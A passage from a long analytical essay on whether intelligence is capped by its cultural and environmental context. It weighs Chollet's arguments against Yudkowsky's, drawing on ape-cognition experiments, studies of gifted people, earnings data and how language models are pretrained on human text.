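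One mind can also match many by making more attempts. Suppose an arrow-maker makes *N* arrows from the same pattern, tests them all and uses the best as her next pattern. If her attempts vary as much as those of *N* different people would, the quality of her best arrow changes by the same amount, −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*). She can do better than the formula by keeping the old arrow as her pattern if all the new ones are worse.

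In practice, she would struggle to replace a society. Her attempts would probably resemble each other more than those of different people would, which makes *b* smaller. The same worry applies to a crowd of identical AI copies. She also has to tell which arrow is best, and a single life is too short to build 4,550 canoes before choosing the pattern for the next one. These obstacles are serious, but they come from a shortage of variety, tests and time. Henrich's model caps populations that are small or that copy badly, and it has no separate limit on what a single mind can do.

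Humanity as a whole had no teacher; as Yudkowsky put it, "we didn't learn from aliens." People built up their knowledge from their own attempts, so a system can in principle improve itself a great deal. But people had the whole natural world to test their ideas against, and it took them tens of thousands of years.

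## What the gap between humans and other apes shows

Chimpanzees have had the same natural world to learn from as people, and as much time. But some six million years after their ancestors split from ours, they have no writing, farms or rockets. Yudkowsky thinks this contrast refutes any version of the context argument that would apply equally well to chimpanzees.

### The chimpanzee rejoinder

In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objected to several of Chollet's claims by applying them to humans and chimpanzees. Chollet wrote that a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Yudkowsky answered that this was true of chimpanzees too, and that it "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." Chollet wrote that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky asked why this doesn't prove that humans can't be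 much smarter than chimpanzees. When Chollet called software one cog in a larger economy, Yudkowsky imagined someone calling a chimpanzee one cog in the ecology and concluding that no "superchimp" economy could ever outgrow the forest's supply of chimp food.

If Chollet's premises were all true of an ape six million years ago, and some of its descendants walked on the Moon, those premises can't establish a low ceiling. A sceptic needs another premise that is true of machines today but wasn't true of that ape.

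Chollet wrote in his essay that intelligence can expand only through "a co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment", and human evolution fits that description well. Hands, upright walking, fire, tools, language and brains changed together over millions of years, and no ape redesigned its own brain. So the rejoinder refutes the claim that surroundings fix a low ceiling for every mind, but it doesn't address the limit premise, which is about what one system can do by its own work.

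### Why the brain grew

In his 2013 paper on returns to cognitive investment, Yudkowsky argued from brain size that more thinking was valuable during human evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, natural selection could favor either a smaller brain that used less energy or a bigger one that did more thinking. If more thinking had been worth little, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

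Yudkowsky concluded that better mental "software" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is similar to what economists call the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that their total spending on lighting rises.

He supported this with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about

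2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations to do so, where *N* is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or roughly 220,000 years if a generation is 25 years. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the brain's evolution would have slowed to a crawl. Yudkowsky sees no sign of that in the fossils.

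He admitted that we can infer very little from this about the size of the returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so there was probably no strong pressure for larger brains in our recent past. Fitness is also an imperfect measure of thinking. If early humans competed for mates who seemed cleverer, a tiny mental advantage could have brought many more children, a benefit that a machine working on a scientific problem doesn't get.

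A bigger difficulty is that culture could have produced the same rising returns. A large brain is more useful when there is more to learn. In 2018 Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published computer simulations in which brains and the stock of knowledge grew together, each making the other more useful. If that happened to our ancestors, extra brain tissue became more valuable partly because their surroundings offered more to learn. Chollet could accept all of this, so the growth of the brain doesn't show whether he or Yudkowsky is right.

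Yudkowsky also argued that each step towards human intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. He would therefore be astonished if they took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. The comparison is of limited use because engineers are not retracing the path of evolution. Computers could write fluent essays before robots could climb a tree as well as a chimpanzee, so the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to which ones engineers will find hard.

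### Two-year-olds and apes

If humans are better than apes at thinking in general, young children should beat apes at tasks of every kind. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from other people, children should be far ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia.

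Each child and ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution they had just seen, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the average proportion of correct responses for each group of tasks and for three single tasks.

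| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that children have an early talent for learning from others and use it to acquire most of the other abilities that set human adults apart. Seed and Tomasello (2010) similarly hold that all primates perceive the same basic world of objects in space, and that uniquely human skills developed recently, along with our cultural way of life.

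The children did better than both ape species on three of the four physical tasks about cause and effect, though, and did worse only on the one that required them to use a stick themselves. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the general talent for reasoning that Yudkowsky's side needs for its argument.

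The ages also make the result hard to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and many were adults. A toddler who equals an adult chimpanzee will soon overtake it. The study can't show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from a brain that is still growing. Culture had also already influenced the toddlers, since they had been using language for about a year.

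### The puzzle box

Lewis Dean and colleagues published a more direct test in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2012). They gave groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Longer sequences of actions earned better rewards, so a group could start with an easy solution and build on it.

Only one of the 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage, although each group had the box for 30 hours. None of the capuchins did. The children had two and a half hours, but at least two children reached the third stage in five of their eight groups. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the harder solutions spread only among the children, who often taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards. The researchers saw none of this in the chimpanzees or the capuchins.

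Chimpanzees can also be slow to give up a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which researchers trained chimpanzees to get a token out of a box by a laborious method, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched at first, but most did once the researchers made the old method much less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave a similar choice to 167 children aged three to five. Most of those who had learned the inefficient method changed to the better one, though many later went back to the old one at least once.

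The difference may be one of degree. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes local techniques for cracking nuts, taking honey and catching termites that chimpanzees appear to have built up in steps, although nobody observed the steps. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation comes from passing things on, whatever the learners' abilities. Baboons reproduced patterns of squares on a touchscreen, and each animal's answers, including mistakes, became the next one's task. The patterns grew more regular and easier to reproduce. But the researchers passed the patterns on, whereas Dean's chimpanzees had to pass things on themselves and rarely managed it.

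These experiments suggest that a modest difference in how animals learn from each other could explain why one species accumulates knowledge and another hardly does. They don't show how much better humans are than other apes at solving a problem that nobody has solved before.

### Hanson and accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson made the cultural argument to Yudkowsky long before Chollet's essay. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008 arguing about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky thought that humans had a better mental architecture than chimpanzees and that this mattered a great deal. Hanson thought the human rise was mostly a one-time gain from being able to share and accumulate knowledge. In his view, the power of a mind or an economy comes mainly from its content, a huge number of small, separate innovations, and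 changes of architecture are rare.

Hanson's main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, even though it had seemed well placed to pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights to be effective, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

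Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought human brains took over, and Engelbart didn't, because of differences in how quickly each gain could be used to make the next and how much early gains helped with later ones. This may be right, but it is hard to test on one failed project that also ran out of money.

The timing of human history supports Hanson. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people lived by hunting and gathering, with brains about as large as ours. An astronaut differs from a hunter of 50,000 years ago mainly in what other people have taught her. Some genes have changed since then, but Yudkowsky himself suspects that many of the recent changes concern things like digesting milk and wheat. The rocket example in his rejoinder therefore exaggerates the difference that brains make, because most of the technological progress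 from stone axes to rockets came after the brain had stopped growing.

Chimpanzees are the best evidence against the strongest form of Hanson's view, because they show that knowledge and skills are useful only to a mind that can take them in and add to them. Chimpanzees have lived near people for as long as there have been people, yet have gained almost nothing from human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that even if we could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra.

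Yudkowsky's paper works through what would follow if Hanson is right that sharing knowledge was a one-time gain. A simple numerical model makes the reasoning clearer. In this model, a society's power is the number of its members multiplied by the share of their thinking that accumulates, except that a society that accumulates nothing has the power of one member.

- A hundred million apes who accumulate nothing have a power of 1.
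- A thousand people who accumulate 1% have a power of 10, so they beat the apes.
- A hundred million people who accumulate 1% have a power of 1,000,000.
- A thousand AI systems that accumulate everything have a power of 1,000, so they lose to the people by a wide margin.

On these assumptions, starting to share matters enormously, but a small group that shares perfectly still can't catch up with humanity. A hundred million such AI systems, however, would have a hundred times humanity's power. The gain from better sharing is therefore "one-time" only if there are never many AI systems or humans already share nearly as well as anyone could. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a species as young as ours had already gained most of the benefit of sharing.

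### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave another explanation of the gap in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for building technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so some simple changes that would have made them much better at those things may have gone unused for a long time. Once these abilities began to improve survival and reproduction, evolution could make those changes quickly. Christiano thought humans have a much smaller advantage at the tasks evolution did shape chimpanzees for. The scores from the toddler study fit this fairly well.

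AI developers, unlike evolution, try to make their systems useful at every stage. They are less likely to leave a large, easy gain in usefulness unused for years, so Christiano expected AI to improve more steadily than the ape lineage did. If he is right, the jump from apes to humans reflects what evolution selected for, and we can infer very little about intelligence from it.

The argument is good, but it depends on developers measuring the right thing. A company that optimises for pleasant conversation might overlook an easy way to make its models better at research. This is less likely now that companies train their systems to write software and run experiments. Christiano's argument also concerns sudden jumps, not upper limits. He expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, with plenty of visible acceleration beforehand, so defenders of the context argument can use his account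 of the apes but can't claim that he shares their conclusion.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed the same question with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He said he had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly convincing, but changed his mind after looking at the details, because a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump and nothing like it would happen when people train AI. He added that our ancestors would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been there to teach them. AI can learn from humans, who can also fill in for whatever it can't yet do.

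Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages our ancestors lacked, such as running on more and more hardware. He also thought it was a mistake to treat culture as a unique oddity of human history. He argued that if something as complicated as human history contained a threshold, the development of AI will probably contain thresholds too, and we don't notice them only because we don't yet know how it will unfold. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't let us predict where they will come or how large they will be.

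### Holding culture constant

If a small change in the brain made culture possible, Yudkowsky can say that a small improvement in a mind led to an enormous gain in power, and Chollet can say that nearly all of that power came from culture. Both descriptions are correct. The gain can't be divided into a share from the brain and a share from culture, because each multiplies the effect of the other.

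To separate the two views, we would have to give two different minds the same learned culture and see how much their reasoning still differed. A large difference would show that better reasoning is powerful in its own right, so going beyond the human level might bring another large gain. If the difference nearly vanished, a better reasoner with the same learned culture would have only a small advantage.

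Raising apes among people comes closest to this experiment. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. She was ahead of him in several ways at first, but she never learned to talk. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, got much further. In a study published in 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, and he carried out about 70% of them correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. Kanzi never went far beyond that level, as children soon do.

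So access to human culture doesn't give an ape the full range of human abilities, and the difference in brains matters a great deal. But these projects equalised only access to culture. Kanzi absorbed less than a child would, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from poorer reasoning and how much from having learned less. The Nicaraguan home signers are the reverse case, because they had human brains but unusually little inherited language. They managed far more than any ape but still struggled with numbers, and they too lived among people with plenty of culture to show them.

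A modern AI system trained on human writing already has a great deal of accumulated knowledge to draw on. It can't repeat the gain of going from almost none to a great deal, so we shouldn't assume that another improvement as large as the one between apes and humans would bring another jump as large. The comparison with apes still counts against inferring a ceiling near the human level merely because minds depend on their surroundings, since our ancestors depended on theirs and still went far beyond them. Comparing people who share a culture, such as those who went to the same schools and read the same books, gives better evidence of how much a better reasoner could add to existing knowledge than comparing humans with chimpanzees.

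## Does exceptional individual intelligence bring proportionate achievement?

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that if the brain were what limits problem-solving, people with IQs far outside the normal range would live equally exceptional lives. They would solve problems that everyone else had thought unsolvable, and they would take over the world. Because they don't, he concluded that something other than the brain sets the limit. He thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would likewise probably end up no more capable than a smart person.

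Scott Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples show that a few brilliant people have achieved extraordinary things, but Chollet's claim is about what exceptionally intelligent people achieve in general. Psychologists and economists have better evidence on that, because they have tested large groups of young people and then followed their careers.

### Terman's children

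In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began looking for the brightest schoolchildren in California. He enrolled about 1,500, most with IQs of 135 or more, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives.

The children in Terman's study did very well as a group. About two-thirds graduated from college, when fewer than one American in ten did, and by middle age more than 80% of the men worked in a profession or in management. But none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the prize for physics, had taken Terman's test as children and scored too low to be included. Chollet cited the study as evidence that gifted people usually lead ordinary lives.

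The two missed laureates, Shockley and Alvarez, are weak evidence about how much intelligence matters. Suppose that one child in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, and that a very high IQ makes this a hundred times more likely. A group of 1,500 such children would then produce 0.15 laureates on average, so we should expect none even if intelligence matters this much. The two cases do show that one test in childhood can miss a great scientist.

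Terman and his colleague Melita Oden also compared the most and least successful men in the group and found that their childhood IQs differed by only a few points. The successful men stood out more for their persistence and confidence, and more often had educated parents. This finding fits Chollet's view better than the Nobel story does, although the group was selected for high IQ, so IQ varied too little to explain much of the difference in success.

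Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for some of his subjects and helped several get into Stanford, so part of their success may be due to the study itself.

### Differences within the top 1%

Terman's test was poor at distinguishing very bright children from extraordinarily bright ones. In 1971 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. He avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for university applicants several years older. Even children in the top 1% for their age got widely different scores.

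In 2005 Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on nearly 2,000 of these children about twenty years later. All had been in the top 1%, but those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income or a tenured post at a leading American university. If there is a threshold above which extra ability stops mattering, it must be higher than the cutoff for the top 1%.

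In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared participants with the same level of degree and found that the higher scorers still produced more patents and scientific publications. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to credentials, such as a degree from a better university, though it doesn't rule out other advantages, such as wealthier parents or more encouragement.

A third report, from 2013, followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. Their achievements were far above average but not nearly as rare as their scores. By the age of 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans, but few, if any, had solved a famous open problem.

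### Earnings in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Chollet wrote about power over one's circumstances as well as discoveries, and income is the closest thing to that power that researchers can measure across a whole population. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, linked the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which about one person in six exceeds. Men in the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them, although Linköping University (2023) reports that their wages were twice the average for the top 2–3%.

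Keuschnigg and his colleagues think that family resources and early luck explain the plateau. They drew on a 2012 mathematical model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In the model, each success makes the next more likely. The most able people gain little from this, because they succeed most of the time anyway. There are many more moderately able people, and a few of them get a lucky start that carries them past the most able, so the people at the very top are mostly lucky and fairly able.

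The plateau supports Chollet's argument less than it first appears to, because it describes how able the top earners are, while his argument is about how much the most able people achieve. Suppose a town has 1,000 moderately able people, each with a 2% chance of getting rich, and ten brilliant people, each with a 20% chance. On average, 20 of the moderately able people and two of the brilliant ones would get rich. Most of the rich would be only moderately able, even though the brilliant people were ten times as likely to get rich.

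The plateau also doesn't appear in data from Finland or Norway. In a preliminary paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish records. The results closely resembled the Swedish ones for the bottom 90% of earners, but average ability then climbed faster as earnings rose. Among men in the top 1% of earners, 29% scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later compared more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway. The abstract of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes the same upward curve in both countries. Men in the top 1% scored a standard deviation above median earners, and hardly any had very low scores.

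Nobody has explained why Sweden should be different. Terviö suggested that the two countries' records might separate earnings from investment income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden hadn't tried hard on the test. VoxEU's *The ability gradient in tax responsiveness* gives the first suggestion a little support, because it describes able Swedish business owners shifting their income in response to taxes. If they took much of their income in forms other than wages, the study would have ranked them too low. But that is a guess, and we shouldn't base a general rule about intelligence on the Swedish result or on its absence in other countries.

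Terviö also found that Finnish men in the top 1% of test scores had wages in the country's top 1% in 11% of the years he examined. That is far more often than chance would produce, but in most years their wages were below the top 1%. He cites similar evidence that about 7% of the men with the best scores on a test of visual puzzles were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

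Pay isn't a very good measure of achievement. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that wages in finance rose sharply without any sign that its workers had become more talented. A mathematician may also earn very little from a theorem that changes her field.

### Chief executives

Running a large company is closer to what Chollet meant by control over one's environment. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the Swedish military's records on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The military had measured the men's height and cognitive ability at 18, and psychologists had interviewed them and rated qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which the paper calls noncognitive ability. The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company (one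 with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) ranked.

| Measure | Share of the population below him |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| The three traits combined | 95% |
| Income from work | 99.9% |

So about one man in six was more intelligent than he was. These chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of that premium to the three traits. However, they found that company size and pay rose almost linearly with the chief executives' scores, with no threshold, although the scores explained little of the variation.

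The study also shows why counting people at the top can understate the effect of ability on achievement. About 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive had gone into management, more than 100 for each man who ran a large company. They couldn't all have had such a job, because each company has only one chief executive. Scientific discovery is less limited in this way, since proving one theorem doesn't stop someone else from proving another.

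The military test also puts about the top 4% of the population in a single band, so a man who was one in 25 got the same score as a man who was one in 10,000. The Swedish studies therefore provide evidence about clever people, but almost none about the extreme IQs in Chollet's argument.

### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

We can see what sort of pattern to expect with a simple calculation. Suppose the correlation between ability and achievement is *r*. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, and the relationship is a straight line, then

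expected achievement = *r* × ability

If the correlation between ability and achievement is *r* = 0.3, someone four standard deviations above average in ability (an IQ of 160, or about one person in 30,000) has an expected achievement 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. About one person in nine exceeds that level. These numbers are illustrative, since the real correlation depends on the kind of achievement and how researchers measure it.

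Achievement may also be multiplicative. A scientist has to choose a good problem, solve it, write up the answer and get others to read it, and a weakness at any of these stages reduces the value of the rest. In that case it makes more sense to apply the formula to the logarithm of achievement. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the typical result for our person with an IQ of 160 is

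e<sup>1.2</sup> ≈ 3.3

times the norm. She would typically achieve about as much as three ordinary people, and in most cases nobody would write a book about her.

Her chance of doing something exceptional would still be much higher than other people's. On the same assumptions, with both measures following a bell curve, she has about a 3% chance of being more than three standard deviations above average in achievement, compared with about 0.13% for a person chosen at random. Extreme ability would then make extreme success more than 20 times as likely, but about 97% of people with that ability would still fall short. Chollet is right that most people with very high IQs don't achieve anything so remarkable, but we would see the same thing even if intelligence mattered a great deal.

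The chief executives roughly fit this picture. The median one was about 3.1 standard deviations above average in income but only 0.95 in cognitive ability, or about 0.3 times as far. With a correlation of this size, people at the top of either scale tend to be less exceptional on the other.

One complication in this calculation is range restriction, which lowers a correlation when everyone in a study has similar ability. The top 1% of a bell curve has only about 31% of the spread of the whole population. A correlation of 0.3 in the whole population therefore falls to about 0.1 within the top 1%, even though an extra point of ability still goes with the same average gain in achievement. This could explain why the most and least successful of Terman's men had such similar IQs. It also makes the differences that Stanley's successors found within the top 1% more impressive.

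The other complication is that IQ scores measure people's rank rather than their amount of intelligence. Test designers set the average at 100 and assign scores according to how rare a performance is. An IQ of 160 therefore doesn't mean 60% more intelligence than an IQ of 100, just as first place in a race doesn't show how far ahead the winner finished.

"Proportionate" achievement is hard to define because nobody knows how much better, in some underlying sense, the best human minds are than the average one. If they are only a few per cent better, then achieving three times as much is a huge return, but if they are ten times better, it is a poor one.

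We also can't assume the line extends to machines. For a machine 100 standard deviations above the human average, the multiplicative formula predicts e<sup>30</sup>, or about ten trillion, times normal human achievement. No one has measured the relationship anywhere near that range, so no data support the prediction.

### Sidis and von Neumann

Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionate achievement, and gave William James Sidis as an example. Sidis's father, a psychologist, began educating him almost from birth, and he entered Harvard in 1909 at 11. He lectured there on four-dimensional geometry soon afterwards. He graduated at 16, taught mathematics for less than a year and then left academic life. He spent most of his remaining years in clerical jobs, wrote a book about collecting streetcar transfers, and died in 1944 at 46.

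Popular accounts give Sidis an IQ of 250 or more, but nobody has traced the figure to a test. His life shows that a brilliant child can become an adult of modest achievement. But he avoided publicity and gave up mathematics as a career, so we don't know what he could have done by working on it for thirty years.

John von Neumann is the usual example of exceptional intelligence that did bring proportionate achievement. He helped to give quantum mechanics a sound mathematical basis, to found game theory and to design early computers. Outstanding scientists who worked with him described him as the quickest thinker they had met.

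John von Neumann's setting helped him a great deal. His father, a wealthy banker, hired private tutors for him, and in his twenties he worked with David Hilbert's circle at Göttingen, then the centre of world mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton later paid him to do research with no teaching duties. He wrote his book on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and his 1945 report on computer design grew out of discussions with the engineers building ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The same talent in a medieval village would have produced none of this work. Even with these advantages, his talent could not save him from cancer, and he died at 53.

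But many other able people had a similar education, worked at the same institutions and could talk to the same colleagues, and hardly any of them contributed to so many fields. Although his surroundings made his achievements possible, they don't explain why he achieved so much more than others who shared them. We would expect this if the effects of ability and surroundings multiply.

The examples of Sidis and von Neumann can't settle whether exceptional intelligence generally brings proportionate achievement. Both were prodigies, but we remember Sidis because he gave up and von Neumann because he didn't, so the answer depends on which example we choose.

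### One design for every human brain

Yudkowsky mainly objects to the inference from people to machines. In the reply MIRI published, he pointed out that Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. He thinks all humans have essentially the same mental design, with small variations in size and detail, so we can't use the differences between people to judge how far a different design could go.

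He supported this with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes to work together, and half the population has each one. Only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, and that person's children would usually lose the combination, so natural selection would rarely favor any of the ten. A complex ability can spread only if nearly everyone already has most of the genes it needs, so a genius can't have a complex mental ability that other people lack.

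The argument doesn't rule out large differences from many small genetic effects that add up, and much of the inherited variation in IQ seems to be of this kind. But these effects operate on the same basic brain. People's brains vary a little in volume, and in 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between volume and IQ. We can't use a weak correlation across such a narrow range to work out what a brain 100 times larger would do.

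Speed is an even bigger gap in the human evidence. Someone with an IQ of 160 has about as much time to think as anyone else. A machine no cleverer than a good mathematician, but a thousand times faster, would do forty years of thinking in about two weeks. No study of gifted people has included anyone with that advantage, which could matter much more than a few extra points on a test. However, the machine might still have to wait for experiments and for other people.

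Yudkowsky concluded that von Neumann's career isn't evidence about whether a vastly larger and faster mind could do extraordinary things or would soon get stuck. In either case, we can easily imagine von Neumann being exactly as impressive as he was.

Chollet also wrote that there was no sign that our opportunities outpace our cognitive potential. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant technology would be no more advanced in a hundred years than it is today. If it will be more advanced, people haven't yet taken every opportunity their surroundings offer. If opportunities open up only one after another, a more powerful mind might still go through them faster.

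This is a good reply to an argument for a ceiling, but a sceptic can use it too. If the human range is too narrow to show whether a ceiling exists, an optimist who accepts Yudkowsky's point can't cite von Neumann, or the patents of Stanley's best students, as evidence that a mind far beyond that range would be correspondingly more powerful. Nobody has observed such a mind at work on science, politics or the design of AI.

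Yudkowsky does have evidence from outside the human range. Apart from the comparison with chimpanzees, his main example is AlphaGo Zero. He argues that nobody, not even von Neumann, could have worked out the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players, but the program did it in three days. This refutes any general rule that no mind can outperform the best humans. As with Deep Blue, though, a sceptic can accept the result and still doubt that it applies to problems without fixed rules and a definite winner.

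## How AI systems absorb human culture, and what text leaves out

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, but developers of large language models start by training them on as much human writing as they can collect. This stage, called *pretraining*, matters to the context argument because it gives the model most of what people have written down to build on.

### Inheritance by prediction

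The developers gather web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model goes through the text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is

−ln *p*

so a probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6. A training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the error smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection.

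Many kinds of knowledge reduce the prediction error. Suppose the text describes how Tukanoan people prepare cassava and has reached the words "let the fibre stand for two more". Grammar is enough to predict a unit of time, but predicting "days" instead of "minutes" takes some information about cassava. Like Henrich's cook, the model can learn the right step without the reason for it. It may well learn the reason too, since chemists have written about cyanide elsewhere.

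Meta reported training its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to get through them. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model had over 100,000 times as much language to learn from. (It also needed far more than a child does to become fluent.)

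The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about one for every 37 tokens of its training text, so it can't have stored all the text word for word. It had to keep patterns useful in many places and lose much of the detail. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare such models to "lossy JPEGs", image files that save space by discarding fine detail. They expect a model to be more accurate about situations that are common in its training data than about rare or new ones.

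People have to teach their culture to every child, which takes about twenty years, and much of what an expert knows is lost when she dies. Developers often repeat pretraining for a new model too, but this takes months, and they can then run as many identical copies as their computers allow. In Henrich's terms, the copying loss *a* between copies is zero. Knowledge is lost before the model is copied, when people write down only part of what they know and when the model compresses what they wrote.

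### The cultural-technology view

Farrell, a political scientist, wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, James Evans, and Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed Hutchins's book. They think a large model is a cultural and social technology that, like print, markets or bureaucracies, gives people access to what others have found out, and that seeing it as an intelligent agent is a mistake. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers AI companies pay to rate the model's answers.

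Farrell and colleagues accept that these technologies do more than store information. A market price summarises a huge number of separate decisions, and a model can turn plain prose into ornate prose or combine ideas from distant fields. But they argue that only agents can investigate a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set new goals, and that larger models of the same design won't gain these abilities. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", and they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't innovate. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their work, also rejects the idea that large models are becoming agents with their own motives.

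One can hold this view and still expect an intelligence explosion. Evans also co-wrote the paper that predicts such an explosion among many people and AI agents and describes language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active".

Gopnik's distinction between transmitting and innovating has some experimental support. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik described a test in which people and language models had to achieve a goal without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot with a round base. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 95%, and GPT-4, the best of the models, about 75%. The models did much better when they only had to say which objects go together.

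Even in 2023, the best model was well above chance and fairly close to a five-year-old. Those models are now very old. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require a player to find out what unfamiliar objects do, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on them suggest that recent systems can discover some things they did not learn from text. Farrell and colleagues' statement that models "simply sample and generate text" fits a model fresh from pretraining better than one that developers have further trained by rewarding answers that pass a test.

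### The laser builders

In the best-known study of what text leaves out, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None had succeeded using only written sources. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, and some who had such contact still failed.

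One difficulty was that the wires between certain components had to be short, and people copying the laser design didn't know that the length mattered. Some people with working lasers didn't know either, because their layout happened to keep the wires short, so they couldn't have included the requirement in an article.

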